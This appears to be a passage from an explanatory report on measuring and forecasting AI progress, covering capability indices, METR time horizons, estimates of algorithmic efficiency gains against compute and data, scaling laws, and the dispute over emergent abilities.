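The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming. Computers can check work in both fields, which makes it easier to train a model by rewarding correct answers. The result is good evidence that progress in those fields sped up during 2024, but it may not apply to work that is harder to check, such as writing or legal advice.

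The cause is also somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. Either the estimate is a few months early, which is quite possible with so few record-setting models, or progress sped up for some other reason.

### Is one number enough?

The index assumes that a model that does better on one benchmark will tend to do better on the others. Krakauer tested this with principal component analysis, a method that psychologists use to study human intelligence. It finds the weighted average of several test scores that varies most between test-takers, and measures how much of the total variation that average accounts for. The average accounted for 90 percent of the variation among 19 language models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40 to 60 percent that is usual among people.

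Part of that 90 percent reflects the passage of time. Models released in 2025 beat models from 2023 on almost everything, so scores on any two benchmarks will rise together even if they test unrelated skills. Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark, and one component still accounted for 77 percent. A model that was good for its date on one benchmark was usually good for its date on the rest. This is fairly strong support for using a single index.

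Krakauer also argues that this general factor has weakened. It accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 percent among those released from April to September 2024, but each figure is based on only seven models. For later models the share was 64 percent, based on only four models and four benchmarks. A statistical check found no reliable second factor in any group large enough to test. Saturation may explain some of the fall, because the small differences left between models on saturated benchmarks are mostly noise, which weakens correlations.

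Krakauer also suggests that models trade some skills against others, because most of the correlations between benchmarks turned negative after he removed the general factor. The correlations averaged −0.24, but this is not evidence of a trade-off, because the average would be about −0.25 whatever the models were like. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the general factor, so removing it makes each model's leftover scores add up to about zero. A high leftover score on one benchmark must then be offset by low ones on others, which makes the correlations negative on average.

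Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found in 2025 that two components explained most of the variation in scores in Epoch AI's own data. The first was close to general capability. He called the second "Claudiness" because it combined strength in coding with weakness in vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models. The single index therefore predicts too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and too high a score for several Claude models on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken.

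These errors matter most when two models have similar ECI scores, because a lead of two points might only mean that more of the benchmarks suited one developer's models. They matter much less for the trend, since the record score rose by about 40 points between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

The fit uses one overall score per benchmark, so splitting a benchmark into two halves would roughly double its influence on the index, even though the questions and answers stayed the same. Developers can also train models for particular benchmarks, which raises the index without a matching rise in other abilities. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that the makers of openly available models do this more, in which case the index understates how far those models are behind.

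### Placing people on the scale

An ECI of 150 does not show how a model compares with a person. In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, tried to add people to the scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It collected published human scores on the same benchmarks, sorted them into groups, and treated each group as another model. GPT-5 is at 2.81 on this scale.

| Group | Estimated capability | Comparable models |
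|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | passed in late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 | above GPT-5 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | far above GPT-5 |

To get this order, the researchers had to leave out eight benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense or simple visual puzzles. When they included all 38, the average human ranked above the domain expert, because ordinary people had mostly taken tests that are easy for people and hard for AI, while the experts had taken hard science exams. The program could not account for the fact that the experts would also have done well on the easy tests. By late 2022, therefore, models had passed the average person only on technical and scientific questions.

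Most groups have only two to four scores, and some of these are poor baselines. The domain expert's position depends partly on the estimate for MMLU and on the GPQA Diamond score of the specialists whose answers helped select the questions. That selection also lowered the skilled generalist's GPQA Diamond score to 22 percent, which is worse than guessing. The "top performer" combines the best GeoBench player with a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so its 4.53 does not describe any actual person.

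The group's second attempt, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), replaced the single capability with four, named fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks that a model works through on its own), and legacy question answering. With four capabilities, the index can represent people who find a visual puzzle trivial but a chemistry exam impossible, and models with the opposite pattern.

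By late August 2026, the best models were probably better than every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. They were about level with skilled generalists on agentic capabilities, and probably better than the average person but worse than experts on fluid intelligence. People still led on legacy question answering, but only because nobody had run the newest models on those tests.

However, the data covered only 6 percent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and the program could not produce a single answer without an added constraint. The researchers therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every skill, so that part of the ranking is an assumption. Even then, four of the ten runs reached a different solution that fitted the scores equally well. In those runs, the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence but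 much closer to passing every human group on agentic capabilities. So the same scores can support opposite conclusions about whether AI has passed ordinary people at abstract puzzles.

The science result also needs care, because the researchers themselves think the tests mainly reward knowing a little about a whole field. On a multiple-choice chemistry test, specialists scored 43 percent and the best model scored 81 percent. Nearly every model since 2023 beats the specialists on this measure, including models that few people would trust to plan an experiment.

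### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, measures tasks by how long they take people instead of using percentage scores. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that shows how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it has a 50 percent chance of success. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time.

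METR's original paper in 2025 found that the longest horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, which multiplies it by 3.4 each year. In January 2026 METR fitted only the data since 2024 and got a doubling time of 89 days, or a factor of 17 each year. Other estimates show a smaller speed-up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the doubling time fell from seven months to four, and *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds an acceleration of only 40 percent, in October 2024. All of these estimates show progress speeding up, but the size of the change depends heavily on which models and dates are included. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* adds that METR measures only coding, which gets a disproportionate share of developers' attention.

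The horizon and the ECI agree well. When Epoch AI launched the index, a rise of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the horizon. At that ratio, a rise of 15 points a year would mean the horizon doubles every four months, while the earlier rate of about 8 points a year would mean it doubles every seven or eight months.

Yet the ECI has risen roughly in a straight line while the horizon has grown exponentially, so progress looks steady on one chart and explosive on the other. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the two charts show the same progress on different vertical scales, and that neither scale measures capability itself. A gradual speed-up on one scale can also be a straight line on another, whereas a sudden break in the trend would show up on any smoothly related scale. The data are not enough to tell whether the change in 2024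 was a sudden break or a gradual speed-up.

METR's set of tasks limits the horizons it can measure, although a horizon has no upper limit in principle. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR cannot tell at what task length the model's chance of success would fall to one half. METR considers values above about 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Measuring longer horizons requires tasks that take skilled people several days, and each is expensive because someone has to be paid to do it.

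## What drove the gains: compute, data and algorithms

Benchmark scores can rise because developers use more computing power, more or better training data, or better algorithms. All three improved over the same years, often in the same systems, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2012. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, or more than a million-fold in ten years. Compute for the very largest training runs grew faster between 2012 and 2018, rising by a factor of 300,000, according to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). If chips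 had doubled in speed every two years, they would have supplied only a factor of 8 in that time. Most of the rest came from spending more and running many more chips at once.

Training datasets also grew. Some later image models were trained on much larger collections than AlexNet's. GPT-3 was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens of text in 2020, dozens of times the size of BERT's 2018 dataset. Whisper was trained on at least a hundred times as much speech as the Switchboard systems.

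More data also means more compute. For a language model, training compute is roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the total was about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Doubling the text would have doubled the compute. Some studies therefore count larger datasets as part of the growth in compute, while others list them separately.

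### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare better methods with more compute, researchers estimate how much extra compute would produce the same improvement as a new method. If an old method needs 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain score and a new one needs 2 × 10²⁰, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 4. A developer who adopts it and also uses ten times as much compute can expect the same improvement as if they had kept the old method and used 40 times as much. Researchers call the product of compute and this gain effective compute.

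A single number can describe a new method's gain only if the method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If it saved half the compute in a small run and nine-tenths in a large one, its gain would be 2 in the small run and 10 in the large one. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the gain as a function *f* of compute, such that the new method with compute C/*f*(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C.

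### Estimates from past image models

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated the gain without training anything. They collected published ImageNet results, with each system's year, training compute, number of training images and top-1 accuracy, and fitted a formula to them:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

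Here σ is the logistic curve, so each term lies between 0 and 1. D has the same form as C, with the number of images in place of compute. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, a system with too little data scores badly however much compute it has.

The formula uses the year as a proxy for the quality of a system's methods, which it doesn't measure directly. Each year adds 0.159 to C. Extra compute adds the same amount when its logarithm rises by 0.159/0.154, or 1.03. One year of better methods therefore had the same effect as using about 2.8 times as much compute, which implies that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months. Refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data gave an average of nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months.

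Erdil and Besiroglu then divided the improvement between pairs of systems into shares for algorithms, compute and data. This is difficult because each share depends on which change comes first. Suppose the old system scores 60 percent and the new one 84. The old system would score 70 with only the new compute and 66 with only the new methods.

- If compute changes first, it adds 10 points (60 to 70), and the methods then add 14 (70 to 84).
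- If the methods change first, they add 6 points (60 to 66), and compute then adds 18 (66 to 84).

Both orders are equally reasonable, so the solution is to average them. Compute gets (10 + 18)/2 = 14 points and the methods get (14 + 6)/2 = 10, or 58 and 42 percent of the improvement. These averages, called Shapley values, come from game theory. Adding data as a third factor gives six possible orders, but the calculation works the same way. The table shows four of the results.

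| Systems compared | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet → ResNet, 50 layers | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet → ResNeXt, 101 layers | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet → ViT-e (a very large transformer) | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt, 101 layers → BiT-L (a larger residual network) | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Across all the pairs, algorithms and compute mattered about equally. Algorithms mattered more in the early years, and compute and data mattered more later. The result was almost the same when the researchers measured improvement in log-odds instead of percentage points.

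Nobody has trained AlexNet with ViT-e's compute, so the scores for such combinations are predictions from the formula. Any mistake in the formula carries over into the shares. Erdil and Besiroglu also had too little data to tell whether the pace of algorithmic progress had changed over time.

### The 22,000-fold estimate for language

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied a similar method to 231 language models. They measured performance by perplexity on three standard collections of text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

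"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extending that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 22,000-fold. Training compute itself grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22 billion-fold.

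No pair of models in Ho and colleagues' data showed even a 10,000-fold gain. They call the extrapolation naive and say it does not show that a tiny model built with all the latest methods could match a large modern one.

By their Shapley calculation, larger models and datasets account for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in language models, and algorithms for 5 to 40 percent. Algorithms accounted for about 7 percent of the improvement between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, and about 40 percent between a model from 2012 and one from 2016, when compute was growing less. Scale played a larger role here than in image recognition, although part of the difference comes from which models were compared.

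Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the formula treats all developers in a given year as having equally good methods. In reality their methods differ, and this affects how much data and compute they choose to use. Suppose the developer with the best methods can beat its rivals with a modest dataset and stops there, while a weaker developer needs an enormous one to keep up. Models trained on far more data will then seem hardly any better in the published results. A regression on those results will underestimate the effect of data and overestimate the gains over time, which are attributed to better algorithms.

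The estimate could also be too low, if the developers with the best methods tend to have the largest datasets. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. The estimated rate was 93 percent when better methods were paired with smaller datasets, and 16.5 percent when they were paired with larger ones.

Whitfill suggests, as a first guess, that the rate of progress published by Ho and colleagues may be about nine times too high. Their estimate is inversely proportional to an exponent that sets how quickly errors fall as data grows. That exponent is 0.04 in their formula, but a similar exponent is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed. Ho and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the range of model sizes in their data.

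If the growth rate were nine times lower, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold. Later experiments found a gain of more than threefold even on tiny models, so the correction is probably too large. But Whitfill's objection is sound in principle, and it applies to almost any estimate based on published models.

A newer estimate is higher still. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combined each model's scores on many benchmarks with its training compute and found that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. Comparing individual models gives far more varied results. Epoch AI, in a review of the evidence, cites GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly rate held for a year, the gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million times. But the two companies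 had different methods at the same time, which is the problem Whitfill describes.

### Retraining image networks

An experiment can avoid this problem by changing the method while holding other things fixed. Hernandez and Brown retrained AlexNet and later image networks from public code, and counted the operations each needed to reach AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of about 79 percent. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as many operations on each pass. A 44-fold reduction over seven years means the compute needed halved every 16 months.

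The measured gain depends on some details of the test. AlexNet reached 99.6 percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The researchers also changed how quickly the newer networks' training slowed down, which often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4.

If compute needs had halved every nine months, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimated, the gain over the same seven years would have been about 650-fold. They attribute some of the difference to the low accuracy target. An old network can reach AlexNet's accuracy with moderate compute, but it might need practically unlimited compute to reach the best modern score. In their formula, compute needs halve every eight months for a top-1 accuracy of 60 percent and in less than one month for 88 percent.

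Hernandez and Brown agree that a factor of 44 is probably too low to measure all algorithmic progress, because it leaves out the advances that made AlexNet's accuracy possible and because the newer networks were designed for much higher scores than AlexNet's. They found faster progress in translation, where a 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 system to reach the same quality.

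### Taking language models apart

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the gains in language models. They trained a small modern transformer and then replaced its parts one at a time with older versions, such as an older way of encoding word order or keeping signals at a stable size. Most of the changes they tested produced gains of less than a factor of 2.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold gain over the older LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The researchers then multiplied this by estimates from other papers of about 3 for better data, 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. The result is about 76, far below 22,000.

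They next trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes to see whether the gap between them grew. Ten times the compute cut a transformer's avoidable error by about 19 percent and an LSTM's by about 14 percent. (Avoidable error excludes the error that no model could remove, since the next word in a text is never fully predictable.) The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to match a fairly weak transformer and 29 times as much to match a stronger one.

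A better balance between model size and data is another improvement whose benefit grows with scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models. For a hundredfold increase in compute, their rule gives about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study in 2022 found that it was better to increase both about tenfold. Ho and colleagues calculate that this change reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and 4 for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from Google.

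Gundlach and colleagues extended both effects to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. At that size, the switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the better balance 3.7 and everything else they counted 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. The first two account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains are added.

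The total is very uncertain because it extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs, which used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Varying the difference between the two slopes by 25 percent gives totals from 485 to 35,860. That range includes 22,000, so the experiment does not show that Ho and colleagues were wrong about the size of the gain. It is better evidence about where the gain came from, because these two changes accounted for most of it throughout that range.

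### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the main estimates as annual gains.

| Study | Method | Task | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | training runs | ImageNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | regression | ImageNet | from 2012 | 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | regression | predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | small runs, extrapolated | predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
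| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | regression | many benchmarks | recent models | 6 |

Small differences between the annual figures compound. A 2.1-fold gain each year becomes about 1,700-fold over ten years, and a 2.8-fold gain becomes about 30,000-fold.

One reason for the disagreement is that the benefit of a better method can depend on scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on the dispute, gives a hypothetical example in which transformers replaced LSTMs in 2018 and nobody improved the method afterwards. If developers kept building larger transformers, their advantage over LSTMs of the same size would keep growing. A regression that uses the year as a proxy for better methods would then show steady algorithmic progress from 2018 to 2025, even though the method had not changed since 2018.

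*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until compute grows as well. The paper presents it as proven that a single multiplier for algorithms is wrong, because better algorithms have helped large training runs more. The evidence suggests this, but the runs behind it were too small to prove it.

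If the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, developers with little compute have benefited much less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms may have given only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of faster chips.

The measured gain also depends on the reference model. For a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, all built in the same way, the gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, while the gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2. Both calculations are correct, but only the comparison with ordinary transformers shows whether current methods are getting better.

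The studies also differ on whether gains from better data count as algorithmic gains. Ho and colleagues cannot separate the two, because a model that learns more from the same number of words may have a better method or better text. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and left it out of their total of 3,360.

A small experiment from September 2026 separated the effects of data and training recipes. The researchers took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data was worth a factor of 12.0 and better recipes a factor of 3.7. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, and carefully selected educational text may help more on those than on predicting ordinary writing.

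Data may matter less in larger models. Filtering out poor text helps a small model a lot because it has little capacity to spare. A large model may do better with more text of lower average quality than with many passes over a small, clean collection. But the experiment left out data that companies buy from experts and text written by other models, both of which could make data more important.

Training on another model's output can appear to save an especially large amount of compute. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, a small model trained on BERT's output, kept 97 percent of BERT's performance for about 3 percent of its training compute. But the 3 percent leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself.

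The falling cost of matching GPT-2 shows how several causes can combine. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training it in 2019, and a program called nanochat now produces a model with similar benchmark scores for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this 600-fold saving might break down into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips and 8 from better data. The essay's author has never trained a language model and offers these numbers only as a plausible split. The total cost is much easier to check than an extrapolated gain of thousands of times.

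### What small runs cannot show

Small experiments need so little compute that researchers can repeat them and change one thing at a time, but they can miss an invention that helps only in large models. In runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, transformers were about 6 times as efficient as LSTMs, but at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP they were 26 times as efficient. Small experiments can also mislead in the other direction, since some ideas work well in them and then fail in large ones.

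Poorly chosen settings can make an old method look worse than it was. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and far less time on large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned both, but they acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap between them. For years, researchers also thought that a simple way of adjusting a network's parameters was much worse for transformers than the usual one, until a 2025 study found that the right settings nearly closed the gap.

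Many inventions also don't reduce the number of operations. Some keep training from breaking down in very large models, some let a model handle longer texts, and some make better use of the chips. FlashAttention, for example, saves time and energy without changing the operation count, so it has a compute-equivalent gain of 1. Without such inventions, developers might not have been able to use a million times more compute. In an experiment on small models, that growth will be counted as a gain from compute, though it depended partly on better engineering.

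These studies cover images and text, and the evidence for speech is thinner. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol, which found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs when modelling speech sounds. The Switchboard results also point to a large gain from methods, since IBM's 2021 system slightly beat Microsoft's 2017 one with less than a sixth of the training data. The IBM system did not necessarily use less compute, though, because its network may have needed more operations per hour of speech.

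### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Most of these estimates measure pre-training. Since 2024, developers have put much more effort into the training that follows, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and which OpenAI used to train o1.

Epoch AI's review cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on tests such as GPQA and MATH, a set of competition problems, as they would have from ten times more pre-training compute. It puts the gains from individual techniques applied after pre-training, such as better prompts and tools, at the equivalent of 5 to 30 times more pre-training compute. These figures come from different tasks and techniques, so multiplying them would not give a meaningful total.

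A tenfold gain in training compute also leaves out the compute used to answer questions, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens for each one. Suppose a company saves 90 percent of its training compute this way but needs 20 times as much compute to answer each question. If it has enough users, the extra compute for answers will exceed what it saved in training. The gain also depends on the benchmark. Longer reasoning helps a great deal on a mathematics problem but hardly at all on a question about the date of a battle, because the answer depends on what the model remembers.

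Some evidence suggests that these techniques have become a leading cause of progress. Reasoning models have improved faster than others on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities rose in the year before its review without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely explanation than methods that help more at larger scales. That data could include the problems models practise on during reinforcement learning, on which developers now spend heavily.

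But researchers can't yet say how fast reasoning training is becoming more efficient, because companies publish too little about how much compute it uses. Anthropic has informally estimated a threefold efficiency gain per year for training after pre-training, without explaining its method. The review's best guess for all stages of training together is a tenfold gain per year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

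## Extending the curves by statistics

Forecasters extend benchmark scores in two main ways. They fit a curve to past scores and continue it to a later date, or they measure how scores change with training compute in small models and estimate what a larger model will score. Either way, they assume that the factors that shaped past scores will keep affecting scores in the same way.

### GPQA Diamond from two scores

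GPT-4 scored about 39 percent on GPQA Diamond in November 2023 and o1 scored about 78 percent in September 2024, a rise of 3.9 percentage points a month. A straight line through those two scores reaches the maximum of 100 percent in March 2025 and an impossible 172 percent by September 2026.

A straight line in log-odds avoids this, because it gets ever closer to 100 percent without reaching it. The log-odds of a correct answer rose from −0.45 to 1.27 in those ten months, or 0.17 a month. Another 24 months at that pace gives 5.38, or a score of 99.5 percent. OpenAI reported a score of 96 percent for GPT-6 Astra that month. The forecast was 3.5 points too high, which is the difference between one wrong answer in 198 questions and about eight. The line reaches 96 percent in August 2025, 13 months before OpenAI's report.

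The table shows how the forecast changes with one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Forecast for September 2026 (%) |
|---|---|
| Scores as reported | 99.5 |
| Guessing alone gives 25 percent | 99.9 |
| Label ceiling of 97 percent | 96.7 |
| GPT-4's score dated to its release in March 2023 | 97.2 |

To correct for guessing, a forecaster rescales the scores so that 25 percent counts as zero. GPT-4's 39 percent then becomes 19, and o1's 78 becomes 71. This lowers GPT-4's score more than o1's, so the line between them is steeper. The correction is right in principle, but it makes this forecast worse.

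Assuming a label ceiling of 97 percent almost removes the error. However, 97 is only an example, and two scores are not enough to estimate the ceiling. Krakauer's estimate of 92 percent, based on eight scores, has already proved too low.

A straight line also fits any two points exactly, so there are no errors to show whether a straight line is the right shape. With 198 questions, chance would put the forecast anywhere from about 98 to 99.9 percent, which doesn't explain the miss. The miss is more likely because o1 was a reasoning model and GPT-4 was not. The slope between them includes the gain from a new training method, and extending the line means assuming that gains of that size will keep coming every ten months.

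### Why an S-curve's midpoint is hard to find early

With more scores, a forecaster can try to estimate the ceiling and the midpoint of an S-curve as well as its steepness. This works badly before the curve has started to bend. For a ceiling *M*, a growth rate *k* and a midpoint at time *t*₀, the early part of a logistic curve is roughly

score ≈ *M* × e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀))

In this formula, a higher ceiling raises early scores and a later midpoint lowers them, so very different curves can start out almost the same. Suppose a benchmark's first three yearly scores are 2.0, 3.8 and 7.4 percent. They fit a curve that levels off at 100 percent and passes its midpoint between five and six years after the first score. A curve that levels off at 50 percent gives 1.9, 3.7 and 6.9 percent, and these differences are too small to detect on a test of ordinary size. Eight years after the first score, the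 first curve is at 84 percent and the second is at 46 percent.

Real records cause the same difficulty. Krakauer fitted a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve (an S-curve that slows down more gradually than it speeds up) to the record scores on five benchmarks, with seven to ten scores for each. He compared the fits with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. AIC differences of less than about 2 are usually too small to favour one shape, and the logistic and Gompertz curves never differed by more than 1.3.

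A curve that fits past scores well can still predict impossible ones. On two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, the straight line had the best AIC, although it must eventually pass 100 percent. On HumanEval, a programming test, the best curve had a ceiling of 104 percent.

Some forecasters avoid the ceilings on benchmark scores by extending the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's time horizon, which have no upper limit. Epoch AI calls the projection of its own capability trend a "naive forecast".

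### From compute to loss

Forecasts from compute start with a regularity called a scaling law. As training compute *C* grows, a language model's loss *L* falls along the curve

*L* = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−*α*)

The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. *A* sets the size of the rest, and *α* sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Researchers estimate *A* and *α* from small models.

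Suppose *E* is 1.7, the avoidable part is 1.0 at 10²⁰ FLOP, and *α* is 0.09. Ten times the compute multiplies the avoidable part by 10^(−0.09), or 0.81. The loss falls from 2.70 to 2.51 at 10²¹ FLOP, 2.36 at 10²² and 2.24 at 10²³. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by less.

Such loss curves are among the most dependable in the field. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) cites work in which the curves span more than seven orders of magnitude. But no one can tell from a loss of 2.24 how many exam questions a model will get right.

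### From loss to a benchmark score

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the traditional two-step method. Researchers first fit a curve that predicts loss from compute, then another that predicts the benchmark score from loss. They often use the model's loss on the benchmark's own questions, which tracks the score more closely than its loss on general text. Meta used this method to forecast multiple-choice scores for its Llama 3 model, with an S-curve for the second step.

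Most of the error enters in that second step. To find out why, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, 2024) traced each step in the calculation of a multiple-choice score, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the model's result followed its training compute.

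The researchers first measured the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this measure had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. When they counted only the listed options and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, that share fell to 40 percent. The correlations fell again when they marked the most probable option as right or wrong.

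The wrong options make scores on multiple-choice questions hard to predict. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2 percent and the most tempting wrong answer 1 percent, so it gets the question right. A larger model has learned that both are plausible, and gives the right answer 6 percent and the wrong one 7 percent. The probability of the right answer has tripled, as the scaling law would suggest, but the model now gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster must also predict how the probability of each wrong option changes.

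Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which takes a model's confidence into account by measuring how far its probabilities for all the options are from a perfect answer. This score also depends on the wrong options, and it did not restore the lost predictability.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

Some scores stay at the level of random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By their definition, nobody can forecast such an ability just by extending the scores of smaller models.

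One example is three-digit addition. Smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no answers right, and scores rose sharply only at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. LaMDA, a Google model, needed about 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with up to about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

Even a model's developers could misread a flat curve. The largest GPT-3 model, given one example, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the design might be the cause and proposed training a model that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

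In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the researcher's choice of metric creates the sudden jumps in models' scores. If a sum has a five-digit answer and the model's chance of getting each digit right is independent of the others, raising that chance from 50 to 80 to 95 percent raises the chance of a completely correct answer from 3 to 33 to 77 percent. Steady improvement on digits can therefore look like a sudden gain in addition. When the researchers counted correct digits instead, larger models got steadily more of them right, Quanta Magazine reported.

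Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, because jumps also occur on tasks where the model only has to choose a category. On six tasks with jumps, they found the loss improved even while the scores were still close to chance. But the loss didn't show how large a model had to be before its score rose.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the metric explanation on MMLU and C-Eval. They replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer, which can change smoothly. The results still improved only after the pre-training loss had fallen below a certain level.

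The metric therefore explains some jumps well, especially on long answers that must match exactly, but probably not all of them. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo themselves accepted that some real jumps could exist. Either way, forecasters have a practical problem, because they must predict the score that the benchmark will report. Smooth progress on single digits helps them with addition, where it is easy to work out the effect on whole answers, but there is no such simple rule for questions about law.

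Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, were more optimistic. They described about 100 public models by a few general capabilities, estimated from each model's benchmark scores. Plotted against these capabilities, several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-curves, which they could predict from weaker models. The method requires scores from models of the relevant kind, so it is less useful for a new, untested kind.

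### Averages and single tasks

Average scores are easier to predict than scores on single tasks. David Owen studied this in 2024 with BIG-Bench, the collection of more than 200 tasks from which BIG-Bench Hard comes. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that he could predict the combined score from training compute, but not individual task scores.

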